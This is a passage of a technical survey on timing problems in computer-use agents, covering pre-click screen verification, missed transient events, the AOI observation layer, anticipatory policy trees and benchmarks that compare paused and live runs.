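
The DOM check works only inside the browser. Xu's alternative, Pre-execution UI State Verification (PUSV), covers the whole desktop. It takes a second screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model was given. PUSV makes three comparisons in order and cancels the click as soon as one fails.

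| What PUSV compares | When it cancels the click | Values on a quiet desktop |
|---|---|---|
| A patch of 160 × 160 pixels around the click point | similarity score below 0.92, where 1 means identical | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| The rest of the screen | more than 0.2% of pixels noticeably different | below 0.04% |
| The list of open windows | a new window with a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title | not given |

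The patch comparison detects changes at the target, and the other two comparisons detect a dialog that opens elsewhere. Xu measured a delay of less than 0.1 seconds per click. Su and colleagues rebuilt PUSV for their own OSWorld runs and measured 1.4 seconds, so the delay depends heavily on how fast the harness can take a screenshot.

Xu recorded no false alarms in 30 trials, but the trials took place on a quiet desktop and were too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The 0.2% limit is also strict for a web page. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, it is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels, so a small animated advertisement anywhere on the page could cancel the click.

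Su and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. On OSWorld, PUSV cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps, although without PUSV the target area had changed for only 1.2% of targeted actions. The cancellations discarded an average of 15 seconds of model output per task. On the changing web pages, agents completed fewer tasks with PUSV than without it, which Su and colleagues attribute to harmless refreshes.

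Screenshots also miss invisible changes, such as a link that keeps its label but leads to a new address. In 45 trials with such changes, PUSV cancelled one click, and only because of an unrelated animation. A DOM check can detect many of these changes, but it can't detect a system dialog that opens outside the browser. A desktop agent that uses a browser would therefore need both screenshot and DOM checks.

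### Which changes matter

Making a check less sensitive reduces false alarms, but the check can then miss changes that matter. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a compact page fingerprint made up of the address, title, number of elements, text length, scroll position and keyboard focus. Ticking clocks and rotating carousels do not change it. *WebFovea* uses the fingerprint after a click to see whether the click had any effect, so ignoring a carousel is useful there. If the same fingerprint were used as a check before the click, it would miss two of the DynWeb problems: a carousel that rotates away from the promotion the agent wants, and a price that rises from $500 to $700 without changing the text length. *WebFovea* had a similar problem with tooltips of equal length, and added a comparison of the text itself for some actions.

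Whether a change matters depends on the task. A change in a share price matters to an agent about to buy the share, but not to one looking for the site's contact page. Su and colleagues therefore use a small model to judge the change just before an action. The model compares the old and new images of the target and answers a few fixed questions, such as whether the same element is still there, whether something covers it and whether it looks disabled. The harness cancels the action if the model reports a problem with at least 80% confidence.

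On the 49 changing web tasks, this check reduced the share of actions with a changed target from 15.9% to 3.6%. It takes about 0.25 seconds, longer than the DOM check. The harness allows at most two cancellations per step, so a page that never stops changing cannot block the agent forever. But the check's questions concern the target and any new dialog, so it could still miss a price change far from the "Buy" button.

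When an agent cancels an action, the model has to think again, and the page may change again while it does. Chen and Wang's controller instead compares the planned action with the latest view of the page, then keeps the action, updates only the outdated position or value, or asks the model for a new decision. In their moving-balloon task, updating the click position alone raised success from 0% to 100%. Such an update would not help with the $700 ticket, because the button is still in the right place and the agent has to abandon the purchase.

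## Events that appear and vanish between screenshots

Some changes appear and disappear between two screenshots, so the agent never sees them. Chen and Wang call these missed events. A check just before the click can't detect a message that has already disappeared. To catch it, the harness has to monitor the page while the model runs.

### The chance of catching a brief message

Suppose a grocery site shows "Friday slots are nearly full" for two seconds, and the harness takes a screenshot every five seconds. The agent sees the message only if it appears in the last two seconds before a screenshot. If the message is equally likely to appear at any moment, the chance is 2/5, or 40%. More generally, a harness that takes screenshots Δ seconds apart catches an event lasting d seconds with probability

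min(1, d/Δ).

The chance of catching a two-second message is 67% with three seconds between screenshots and 25% with eight seconds. Tasks that depend on several brief messages are much harder. At five-second intervals, the chance of catching three separate two-second messages is 0.4³, or about 6%.

When an agent's action triggers a message, the message's timing depends on when the agent acts. If a site shows "Saved" for two seconds right after a click, a harness that waits one second before taking a screenshot will always capture the message, while one that waits three seconds will always miss it. Waiting longer reduces the number of screenshots taken too early, but it can also cause the agent to miss more events.

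A carousel repeats its content, but each screenshot shows only one slide. If five slides stay up for four seconds each, the carousel repeats every 20 seconds, and an agent that takes a screenshot exactly every ten seconds will only ever see the same two slides. Real intervals vary, so the agent would eventually see the other three, but it can't know in advance how many screenshots that will take. Video is harder to capture, because a screenshot shows a single frame without motion or sound.

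### Why a longer history does not help

Keeping more old screenshots doesn't solve the problem because, as Li and Shi point out, the extra images only show the page after earlier actions, not in between. If the harness didn't capture the message about Friday slots, no screenshot in its history contains it.

Storing past observations helps an agent remember what it has seen, but only up to a point. Chen and Wang varied the number of observations that their controller stored while it worked through 100 tasks on changing pages. It solved 41 tasks with no stored observations, 49 with four and 47 with sixteen, although storing sixteen required a third more input than storing four.

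A log of DOM changes, like the one used to detect stale actions, could preserve the text of a message that has disappeared, but not what a video showed or what someone said in a meeting.

### DynaCU-Bench and the Agent-Computer Observation Interface

Li and Shi built DynaCU-Bench to measure how much agents lose by looking at the page only every few seconds. It has 100 browser tasks in ten families of ten tasks each, and each run ends after 15 steps or when a time limit expires. Another 50 tasks use silent pages that never change, to check that a new method doesn't make agents worse on ordinary pages.

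Their remedy, the Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI), is a software layer that fits around an existing model without retraining it. It has three parts:

1. Between steps, AOI samples the screen about three times a second. It keeps a frame if at least 1% of the pixels have changed since the last frame it kept, up to five frames per step.
2. When the page plays sound above a set volume, a speech recogniser transcribes it.
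3. In the same call in which the model chooses an action, it also writes a short note on what is new on the screen. The harness keeps these notes as text after it discards the old images.

AOI also gives the model a structured record of each step and a list of the page's buttons, fields and other interactive elements.

The table shows how many tasks in each family Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved with and without AOI.

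| Family | What the agent has to follow | Screenshots only | With AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | spoken narration | 0 | 9 |
| Meeting | slides and speech | 2 | 10 |
| Phone | instructions in a simulated call | 1 | 9 |
| Interview | spoken questions | 7 | 9 |
| Screencast | recordings of a terminal or code editor | 4 | 9 |
| Carousel | rotating content | 4 | 9 |
| Transient | messages and banners that close by themselves | 4 | 9 |
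| Dashboard | figures that update live | 8 | 8 |
| Collaboration | other people's edits to a shared document | 3 | 8 |
| Games | moving or timed targets | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 38 | 82 |

In one task, the agent had to count how many reviews in a carousel contained the word "excellent". The carousel showed one of its five reviews at a time. With AOI, Claude wrote a note on each review it saw, and in the third step an extra frame captured part of another review during a transition. Claude then gave the correct answer, two.

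One meeting task asked for a new launch date, which a speaker announced aloud. The agent without AOI never received the date. It chose "wait" 15 times and ran out of steps, which looks like indecision in its log. With AOI, the agent received a transcript of the announcement and filled in the date on its second step.

Claude solved 38 of the 100 tasks from static screenshots alone, including seven interview tasks whose questions it could not hear, so Li and Shi's description of the tasks as unsolvable that way is too strong. AOI made no difference on dashboards because they often still show the relevant figure when the next screenshot is taken. Performance declined on games because AOI's extra processing delays each action.

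### Results with the models unchanged

Most of the other models also improved substantially. The middle column of the table below gives the score with AOI's structured prompt but without extra frames, transcripts or notes.

| Model | Screenshots only | With the structured prompt | With full AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 57 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 46 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 48 | 57 |
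| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 34 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 29 | 45 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 21 | 34 |

Gemini 3 Flash's gain of nine tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.18), while the other five gains are statistically significant. Li and Shi also tested Grok-4, but its slow responses kept its score down regardless of what it could see.

Each score comes from a single run of 100 tasks. When Li and Shi ran Claude with AOI twice more, it solved 78 and 76 tasks, so Claude's usual gain from AOI is probably a little below 44. The models are several releases old, and current ones may score higher with or without AOI.

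Claude also needed fewer steps with AOI, 4.8 per task compared with 10.7 without it, and the estimated cost fell by half. The average task still took slightly longer, 46 seconds instead of 41, because AOI took time to process frames and sound.

### How much of the gain came from seeing more

The structured prompt alone raised Claude's score from 38 to 57, which is 19 of the 44 points. The plain agent already received a text history of its earlier steps, so the important addition was the list of page elements. This list improves grounding but doesn't show the model events it missed.

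On the 50 static tasks, Claude solved 43 without AOI and all 50 with it, although AOI captured only seven extra frames in total and no sound. These pages never changed, so the gain can't have come from catching missed events.

The element list can matter a lot even when an agent perceives everything. OpenAI's speech model gpt-realtime-2 received live sound and screenshots for 12 of the speech tasks and transcribed the speech almost perfectly, but it completed only two of them. In one of the failures, it heard the name "Dr. Sarah Chen" but could not find the form field for it. With AOI's element list, it completed 11.

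Much of the rest of the gain came from sound. The four task families that depend on speech (podcast, meeting, phone and interview) account for 27 points of Claude's 44-point gain. These 27 points overlap with the 19 from the structured prompt, because the element list also helped on speech tasks. Most failures on these tasks were interface failures, since the model never received the information it needed, but more frequent screenshots would not have fixed them.

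The extra frames contributed less than the design of AOI might suggest. Li and Shi added the parts one at a time:

| What Claude received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 57 |
| … plus extra frames | 58 |
| … plus speech transcripts | 64 |
| … plus its own notes | 82 |

The frames alone added one point. How the harness chose them made little difference, because five methods, including random choice, all scored between 56 and 58. The frames became more useful once the model described them in words. When Li and Shi removed only the frames from the full system, Claude's score fell ten points, from 82 to 72.

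Writing notes could help the model by making it work out what it is looking at, and keeping them could help by giving it a memory. To separate the two effects, Li and Shi let Claude write notes but deleted them after each step. It solved 74 tasks, compared with 64 without notes and 82 with notes it could keep. The gain from writing notes could be chance (p = 0.12), and the evidence that keeping them helps is only moderately strong (p = 0.039). A review of ten tasks that Claude no longer solved when its notes were deleted found only two in which an earlier note had contained the crucial fact.

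Adding the notes raised Claude's combined score on the podcast, meeting and phone tasks from 9 to 28 out of 30, while its total for the other seven task families fell from 55 to 54. Podcast and phone tasks involve almost no extra frames, so the notes probably helped Claude use what it heard. This makes it somewhat less likely that they mainly helped with images.

About ten of Claude's 44 points therefore probably came from seeing images between the usual screenshots. The same frames had different effects on other models, adding six points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but taking away two for GPT-5.4 and twelve for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 45 tasks with the frames and 57 without them. In a smaller test, images of random noise seemed to harm Gemini 3 Flash about as much as real frames did. Extra images may make it worse at choosing where to click, although the differences in that test were small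 enough to be chance.

Two other tests suggest caution. Su and colleagues later ran AOI without sound or the element list on 49 of the tasks and found no improvement over the plain agent (37.4% compared with 39.5%). Li and Shi tried 12 tasks with different recordings and a different voice synthesiser, and Claude solved 11 both with and without AOI. Without AOI, it solved all nine speech tasks in that set although it couldn't hear them, so those tasks evidently didn't require hearing and can't show whether AOI helps.

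### Why stronger models gained more

In Li and Shi's tests, the same extra information usually helped the stronger model more. This suggests that missed events were not the only obstacle, because otherwise the models should have gained about equally. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the larger model rose from 22 to 64 tasks and the smaller one from 18 to 42. Fara-7B, the smallest model in the study, gained only 17.

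The results by difficulty support the same conclusion. On the 30 hardest tasks, AOI raised Claude's score from 6 to 20 but Fara-7B's only from 3 to 4. On the 30 easiest, Fara-7B improved from 9 to 19. The small model could use the information AOI provided when the task was simple, but not when it also had to combine several facts.

GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern, because it started one point below Claude and gained less than half as much. Still, the results suggest that observation and reasoning both limit agents, since a model can't reason about a message it never received and a weak model may fail even after receiving it.

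### Brief prompts in desktop tasks

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, tested missed events in a wider range of programs. Their DynamicGUIBench has 149 tasks in ten applications, including 38 in the Chrome browser. The tasks fall into four groups:

- a warning or dialog interrupts the work;
- the task refers to something recent, such as the last setting the user chose;
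- the order of a list changes, as in an inbox;
- the right action depends on something in a text, image or video.

In one task, a page briefly shows a "Cache Error" prompt with an instruction to click Refresh. An agent that misses the prompt sees only a login page and clicks "Login" repeatedly.

The best existing agent, running the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, solved 15.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 solved 8.7%. These low scores reflect more than missed events, because the same two models solved only 25.8% and 17.2% of tasks on the ordinary OSWorld benchmark.

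Liu, Pan and colleagues then built an agent called DynamicUI, which records the screen throughout the run. It groups similar frames, captions one frame from each group and selects the captioned frames that seem relevant to the task. If none seem relevant, it divides the recording into more groups and tries again. DynamicUI also has a second model that reviews progress and suggests what to do next, and a step that corrects mismatches between the agent's stated plan and what it did.

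With Qwen3-VL-8B as the main model and GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer, DynamicUI solved 22.1% of the tasks. Selecting frames raised the score from 15.1% to 17.4%, or about three more tasks. Adding the reviewer raised it to 20.8%, and the correction step added the remaining 1.3 points. The reviewer also saw the selected frames, so its contribution didn't come purely from reasoning. The result depended heavily on the reviewer's quality. When Qwen3-VL-8B was also the reviewer, the full system solved only 11.3% of the tasks, less than the plain agent.

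Sampling frames at even intervals helped less than selecting them, with 16.8% for one frame and 16.4% for three. But in Li and Shi's tests, how frames were selected made no difference. A likely reason is that AOI chooses among frames from the few seconds since the last step, while DynamicUI searches a recording of the whole run, most of which is irrelevant to the next action.

### When the agent decides how long to watch

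In both of these benchmarks, the usual harness controls when the agent sees the screen. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to the agent. Its benchmark, LivingScreen, is a browser-based copy of a short-video app with 499 tasks and 1,528 videos. The agent can take a screenshot or record a clip, choosing the clip's length and frame rate. It can also pause a video or go back to a moment it missed.

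In some tasks, the agent has to like a video or jump to a certain time. In others, it has to compare several videos, or find and report those that break a rule. People completed 94.0% of the tasks and watched 9.7% of the available footage. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 69.3% and watched 11.9%.

On tasks that required understanding the videos, people looked only briefly at 52% of them, watching no more than a tenth of each. None of the four best agents did this for more than 26% of the videos. The agents skipped more videos entirely than people did and spent longer on many of the rest.

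Yao and colleagues examined 100 runs from each of these four agents. The agents watched too little of a relevant video in 39% to 61% of runs, depending on the agent. In 25% to 43%, they spent too long on a video that was irrelevant or that they had already understood. Some runs contained both mistakes.

GPT-5.5's low overall score on LivingScreen (29.8%) comes partly from trouble operating the app, not only from poor choices about what to watch. The model, which receives sets of images instead of video, completed only 50.9% of the simple action tasks, while people completed all of them.

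Instructions on how to watch videos did not improve the agent's performance. Yao and colleagues told one model, Seed-1.8, to glance at each video first and watch longer only if it looked relevant, as people do, and its success rate fell from 65.6% to 59.4%. Telling it to watch more or less changed how much it watched but also lowered its success rate. Keeping two or three recordings in view instead of one did not help either. These tests cover only one model, but they point to a capability limit, because the agent could have seen everything it needed.

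## Correct decisions that arrive too late

An agent can see everything it needs and choose the right action, yet still fail because the action reaches the page too late. This failure is hard to recognise in a log, which shows sound reasoning followed by a click that did nothing. Chen and Wang therefore record both when the agent chose each action and when the action reached the page.

### Why more reasoning can lower the success rate

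On a timed task, the action has to be correct and has to arrive before the deadline. If L is the time from the event to the agent's action and D is how long the chance stays open, then

P(success) = P(correct) · P(L ≤ D | correct).

Longer reasoning tends to make a decision more likely to be correct but less likely to arrive in time. Suppose a grocery site holds a newly freed Friday slot for eight seconds. A quick answer is right 70% of the time and arrives in time in 95% of those cases, so it succeeds about 67% of the time. A longer answer is right 90% of the time but arrives in time in only half of those cases, so it succeeds 45% of the time. If the site held the slot for a minute, both answers would arrive in time and the longer one would succeed more often.

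*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a simulated phone with email, calendar, shopping and taxi apps, where the clock keeps running while the model reasons. In one timed task, the agent messages some colleagues and must order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 5.2% of the timed tasks with minimal reasoning, 2.3% with low and none with high. Its average score across all types of task rose from 18.2% with minimal reasoning to 34.6% with low and 42.1% with high.

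Two studies of newer models compared reasoning settings in paused and live runs. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used 100 small games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 games and 30 web tasks, including a live auction and cinema seat booking.

| Model | Benchmark | Reasoning effort | Paused | Live |
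|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gym-Anything-RT | low | 58% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gym-Anything-RT | very high | 75% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Realtime-Bench | low | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Realtime-Bench | high | 58% | 8% |

Tang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped all six models when tasks were paused, but the results on live tasks were mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol's live score fell from 16% to 8%, but that is a difference of four tasks out of 50 and could be chance. The evidence that more reasoning loses its benefit on live tasks is stronger than the evidence that it makes results worse.

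### The policy-tree experiment

These comparisons show that delay hurts performance, but not whether an agent could avoid it by thinking ahead. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a page that briefly displays a prompt to press one of three keys: F12, Enter or Esc. The agent knows the three options in advance, but not which one it will need or when. It succeeds if the right key press reaches the server before the prompt disappears.

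A reactive agent looks at the page, waits, and generates an action once it sees the prompt. The alternative, Adaptive Anticipatory Policy Trees (AAPT), uses the same model with the same weights but prepares its responses in advance:

1. While the page is quiet, the model writes a set of conditional responses, such as "if the prompt requests Enter, press Enter", each with a deadline. This takes about 1.8 seconds.
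2. A small program checks the screen 30 times a second for changes.
3. When the prompt appears, the model receives the new image and the list of conditions, and returns the label of the one that matches, or "none".
4. The program checks that the choice is still allowed and recent enough, then presses the prepared key. If the check fails, it presses nothing and the agent plans again.

Dong and colleagues compared a reactive agent with a policy tree in 42 pairs of trials with a deadline of 650 milliseconds, using Holo-3.1-35B-A3B, an open model trained for computer use. Both agents in a pair faced the same hidden sequence of events. The reactive agent succeeded in 21 trials (50%) and the policy tree in 33 (79%), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0018).

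The researchers recorded no wrong actions for either agent, but only because they counted a wrong key press that arrived after the deadline as a miss. The policy-tree agent did this in three trials. In five of its other six failures, it chose the right key too late.

### Why the result points to generation time

Besides being faster, the policy-tree agent had the advantage of having considered the possible prompts beforehand. Dong and colleagues therefore tested two more agents that planned ahead but still generated their action when it was due. One planned a fixed sequence of actions, and the other predicted two steps, carried out one, and planned again. Each scored zero out of 42 at 650 milliseconds and again at 600.

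The table shows how long each agent's decisive model call took and how many tokens (word fragments generated one at a time) it produced.

| Agent | Decisive call | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Policy tree | 273 ms | 30 tokens |
| Reactive | 411 ms | 48 tokens |
| Fixed sequence | 459 ms | 60 tokens |
| Predict and replan | 484 ms | 66 tokens |

The last two agents wrote out their predictions along with the action, so planning ahead made their decisive answers longer. Reaction times on this page barely vary between trials, so an extra 50 to 75 milliseconds can make nearly every key press miss the deadline. Planning ahead helped only when it reduced the text the model had to generate after the prompt appeared.

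The predict-and-replan agent gives the clearer comparison because the fixed-sequence agent had a second reason to fail. Its actions could not depend on which key the page requested.

AAPT still has the model write about 30 tokens to name a branch, although Dong and colleagues describe it as acting without generating new text. The experiment therefore compares a short answer with a longer one. In a further test, they replaced the model's choice with a program that instantly picked the correct branch. Success rose by roughly another 15 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

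### How much quiet time the agent needs

Preparation helps only if the agent finishes it before the event. Dong and colleagues express this as a sizing rule:

T_cover ≥ L_p95 + M.

T_cover is how long the prepared responses must remain usable, L_p95 is the time within which the model finishes 95% of its plans, and M is a safety margin. Planning took up to about 1.9 seconds and the margin was 0.5 seconds, so the rule gives a T_cover of about 2.4 seconds. It also predicts that the agent needs about that much quiet time before the event.

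The researchers tested the prediction by varying the quiet time. With 0.5 or 1 second, the policy-tree agent failed all 42 trials because the prompt appeared before the plan was ready. It succeeded in 36 trials with 2 seconds, one fewer than the reactive agent, and in all 42 with 4 seconds. These results fit the rule but narrow the threshold only to between 2 and 4 seconds.

The test also doesn't show how large the advantage is above the threshold. With 4 seconds of quiet, the reactive agent scored zero for an unrelated reason. After about eight idle checks of the page, the model began writing its actions in a format the harness rejected.

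### Where preparation stops helping

The gain appears only in a narrow range of deadlines. Before collecting any data, Dong and colleagues originally chose 700 milliseconds as the deadline for their main test. At that deadline the policy tree succeeded in 40 trials and the reactive agent in 37, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.25). The 650-millisecond result comes from a later run with new trials, and they also chose that deadline in advance.

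They also showed the gain on only two models, which share an architecture. On the second, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the policy tree succeeded in 78% of 126 trials and the reactive agent in 34%. But in the main block of 42 pairs, the reactive agent pressed a wrong key in 57% of trials, so the gain probably came partly from better choices and not only from faster ones.

Four other models did not benefit from preparation. Two needed 1.5 seconds or more to pick a branch, one often wrote invalid plans, and one picked the right branch only 39% of the time. When given perfect branch selection, that last model succeeded in 22 of 42 trials, compared with 12 for its reactive version. So although preparation addresses a timing problem, a model must write valid plans and choose branches quickly and accurately to benefit from it.

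Preparation can also introduce errors. In a version with five possible keys, the policy-tree agent pressed no wrong keys when its plan was limited to five branches, but pressed wrong keys in 15 of 42 trials when the limit was seven. The model had filled the spare branches with catch-all conditions such as "unknown prompt" and given them a default key.

Of 39 DynaCU-Bench tasks, the reactive agent solved seven and the policy tree solved six. The four tasks that only the policy tree solved were all dashboards with deadlines, where the model could list the possible responses beforehand. The five that only the reactive agent solved needed several steps in a row, or a value or position that the page revealed late. This split is clear, but it is based on only nine tasks.

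A model can also prepare by writing code. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run its own scripts during the live games, its success rate rose from 9% to 31%. In the moving-keyboard game, a script found each key by matching images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Unlike Dong and colleagues' prepared responses, scripts like this can handle positions that change at the last moment.

### Slow calls and better models: the case of Grok

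The policy-tree experiment concerns delays of fractions of a second. When Li and Shi tested xAI's Grok-4, each call took 80 to 180 seconds, and on harder DynaCU-Bench tasks the agent ran out of time after one or two steps. It solved four of the 100 tasks, and 25 when AOI supplied extra information about the page.

They then tested two later variants.

| Model | Screenshots only | With AOI |
|---|---|---|
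| Grok-4 | 4 | 25 |
| Grok-4-fast-reasoning | 19 | 47 |
| Grok-4.3 | 25 | 65 |

Li and Shi use the AOI scores to attribute about 22 points of improvement to lower latency (25 to 47) and about 18 to a better model (47 to 65).

The evidence for this split is weak. It depends on the fast variant differing from Grok-4 only in speed, but they are different models and may also differ in how well they reason. It also depends on Grok-4.3 being no faster than the fast variant, and Li and Shi give no call times for either. Each score comes from a single run, so each difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. The scores without AOI suggest a different split, with 15 points for latency and six for the model.

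The broader finding is much more certain. An agent that has time for only one or two actions can't complete a task that needs five, however well it reasons, so its low score is weak evidence of poor judgement. Running the same model on faster and slower servers would better separate the effect of speed from that of reasoning.

### Does speed count as capability?

Under the counterfactual test, a late action is an interface failure, because the same model would have succeeded if the page had waited. But many researchers who build timed benchmarks treat timeliness as part of an agent's ability. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that agents must make judgements that are timely as well as logical. Froger and colleagues list time among the capabilities that Gaia2 measures.

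A concert ticket sale doesn't pause while a web agent decides what to do. If the agent works out how to buy a ticket only after the sale has ended, its correct decision doesn't help the user.

Speed depends partly on the servers, so the same model can meet a deadline on fast hardware and miss it on slow or overloaded hardware. Froger and colleagues' own results support this objection. When they removed the time that models spent generating text, GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4% on the timed tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Both models could evidently work out many of the answers, but they still failed most of the tasks, so generation time was not the only obstacle.

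Wen and colleagues avoid the hardware problem by measuring time in tokens. Their three games advance one step each time the agent generates a set number of tokens, however long that takes. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 with 4,000. An agent that limited its reasoning acted in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

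A third design, AgileThinker, ran a slow planner and a fast decision-maker side by side and let the fast one read the planner's unfinished reasoning. It scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games. How an agent divides its time therefore matters even when hardware makes no difference. But Wen and colleagues built the test to compare agent designs, not models, and it moves far more slowly than most web pages. On DeepSeek's servers, 8,000 tokens took about six minutes.

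Tang and colleagues tested current models with a similar clock, counting 64 tokens as one second. Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning solved 70% of tasks in paused runs, 14% in live runs and 30% on the token clock. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 70%, 24% and 34%. So most of the gap between paused and live runs remained when every model generated tokens at the same speed.

The size of the remaining gap depends on the chosen token rate, so it isn't a fixed limit of the models. With low reasoning, Claude solved 30% of tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64 and 62% when generation took no time. A fast enough server would remove this part of the problem, but speed alone isn't sufficient. Jev 1.13, which usually answers in under a second, solved only 8% of the tasks in all three of its live attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36%.

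Some late actions do reflect poor judgement by the model. In a game of Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, but it kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds. Tang and colleagues used an AI judge to review 2,326 failed live runs, and it attributed 19% of them mainly to reasoning that did not adapt to the time available.

Training can improve this judgement. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on games that kept moving while it reasoned. They added new observations partway through its reasoning and gradually increased the time pressure. In Snake, with a move due every 50 tokens, the version trained under time pressure earned a reward of 0.85, compared with 0.02 for a version trained on games that paused while it reasoned. The version trained under time pressure also earned 0.60 on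 a variant of the game that it had not seen in training. Both versions started from the same model and faced the same token deadlines, so the improvement came from training, not faster hardware. The evidence comes from simple games, and Schneider and colleagues note that most computer use involves pages that change only when the agent acts.

Generation speed is therefore best treated as a property of the whole system, but knowing when to stop reasoning is partly a capability of the model. The counterfactual test can't distinguish slow generation from a failure to stop reasoning in time. Pausing the Gomoku clock would have let the model finish its move, so the test would have classed a pacing failure as an interface failure. Running the same model at several generation speeds and recording how many tokens it uses would help separate the two causes.

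### Which web tasks have short deadlines

Dong and colleagues collected 19 documented time limits from real systems. None of those under one second involves a decision on a website. They are for things like blocking a blow in a fighting game, pressing a key while a computer starts, or making the second click of a double-click. The limits most relevant to web and app users are longer:

| Event | Time available |
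|---|---|
| Brief message on Android | 2 or 3.5 s |
| Default pop-up message in Bootstrap, a common web toolkit | 5 s |
| Warning before a session expires, under web accessibility rules | at least 20 s |
| One-time login code | usually 30 s |
| Login approval through the Duo app | 60 s |

The reactive agent in the policy-tree experiment needed only about 0.6 seconds because it ran on dedicated hardware and wrote very short answers. Ordinary web agents are much slower. With the 6.5-second average gap that Xu measured, an agent would usually be too late to press "Undo" in a message that disappears after five seconds, but it could answer a session warning in time. Grok-4, at 80 seconds or more per call, would miss every fixed limit in the table.

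Auctions, ticket sales and seat bookings can also close within seconds because other buyers are competing for the same item. On Realtime-Bench's 30 web tasks, which include several of these, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people only 7.3%. People did better in the games, at 72.0% compared with 31.7% for the best agent. Tang and colleagues suggest that the participants needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules on the web tasks, which the agent could read quickly. The result shows that a slow reaction matters less when reading the instructions takes up much of the available time, but it doesn't show that agents would beat experienced buyers.

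## Experiments that change the timing and keep the model

To find out whether timing caused a failure, researchers can run the same model on the same task and change only the timing. Two studies from November 2026 do this. ChronotopeGym, a set of small test tasks by Chen and Wang, controls when the page changes. NightWatch, a system by Su and colleagues, instead controls when the agent looks at the page and when it acts. Timing decided most outcomes in ChronotopeGym, but better timing barely changed the success rate on ordinary desktop tasks.

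### Four timestamps

Two responses can take equally long and fail for different reasons. Chen and Wang therefore record four moments in each response:

- **Change (E):** something relevant to the task changes on the page.
- **Observation (O):** an image of the page reaches the controller, the part of the harness that calls the model and sends its actions.
- **Decision (D):** the controller fixes the action and can no longer revise it.
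- **Receipt (A):** the application receives the click or keystroke.

In two of their runs, the agent had to click a notification, and the click was received 400 milliseconds after the observation. Both clicks failed. In one run, the notification disappeared while the click was on its way, so faster delivery would have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the controller decided to click, but the controller's newest image still showed it, so the controller needed a more recent image.

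Both clicks were stale in the usual sense, but neither was "stale" in Chen and Wang's narrower sense. They would call the first "invalidated", because the page changed after the decision. The second doesn't meet their definition of "stale" because no image of the change had reached the controller before it decided.

### Paused, Replay and Live

ChronotopeGym runs each task under three conditions: Paused and Live, which were described earlier, and Replay. Replay shows the agent the same changing images as Live, at the same times, but accepts any action that was valid for the initial image. For example, if the target is a drifting balloon, the agent sees it drift, but a click on its original position still counts.

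Replay separates two effects that comparing Paused and Live runs alone would mix. If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing images themselves confused it. If it does worse in Live than in Replay, the page changed in a way that made its action invalid.

The five tasks differ in what the change affects:

| Task | What the agent must do | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearing Notification | click a temporary button | the button disappears | after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 s |
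| Moving Balloon | click a balloon | the balloon's position | steadily, at up to 16 pixels/s, or in one jump of 96 pixels |
| Expiring Authenticator Code | type a four-digit code | the correct code | after 2 s |
| Displaced Button | click Continue | a banner pushes the button down | after 2 s |
| Reversing Trading Signal | buy, sell or wait according to a rule | the correct action | after 2 s |

The code, button and jumping-balloon tasks also have control versions in which the change comes after 14 seconds, by which time the agent has normally responded. An agent that fails the control version too has probably misread the code or aimed badly.

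Chen and Wang let an agent into the timing tests only after it had passed the task in Paused. This screening makes it easier to attribute later failures to timing, but it also means the results don't measure how often agents fail for lack of ability.

### Actions that arrive in time and still fail

The main agent used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. On the notification task, it succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial. It failed in every Live trial with a four-second limit because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and so acted too late.

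On the balloon and trading tasks, the agent responded before the deadline, but its success rate fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live. The balloon, moving at 8 pixels per second, had drifted away from where the agent clicked, and the trading signal had reversed. The model could handle the changing images, since it scored 100% in Replay.

Chen and Wang then repeated the balloon task with response time held constant as well. The two sets of trials used the same model call, decision time and receipt time, and differed only in which image supplied the click position. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the initial image always missed and clicks based on the latest image always hit. Slower or worse reasoning cannot explain the difference, because the speed and quality of the reasoning were the same in both sets.

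### The arithmetic of a moving balloon

If an agent aims at the centre of a balloon that moves at a constant speed, the click misses the centre by

error = speed × delay,

where the delay runs from the image that supplied the position to the arrival of the click.

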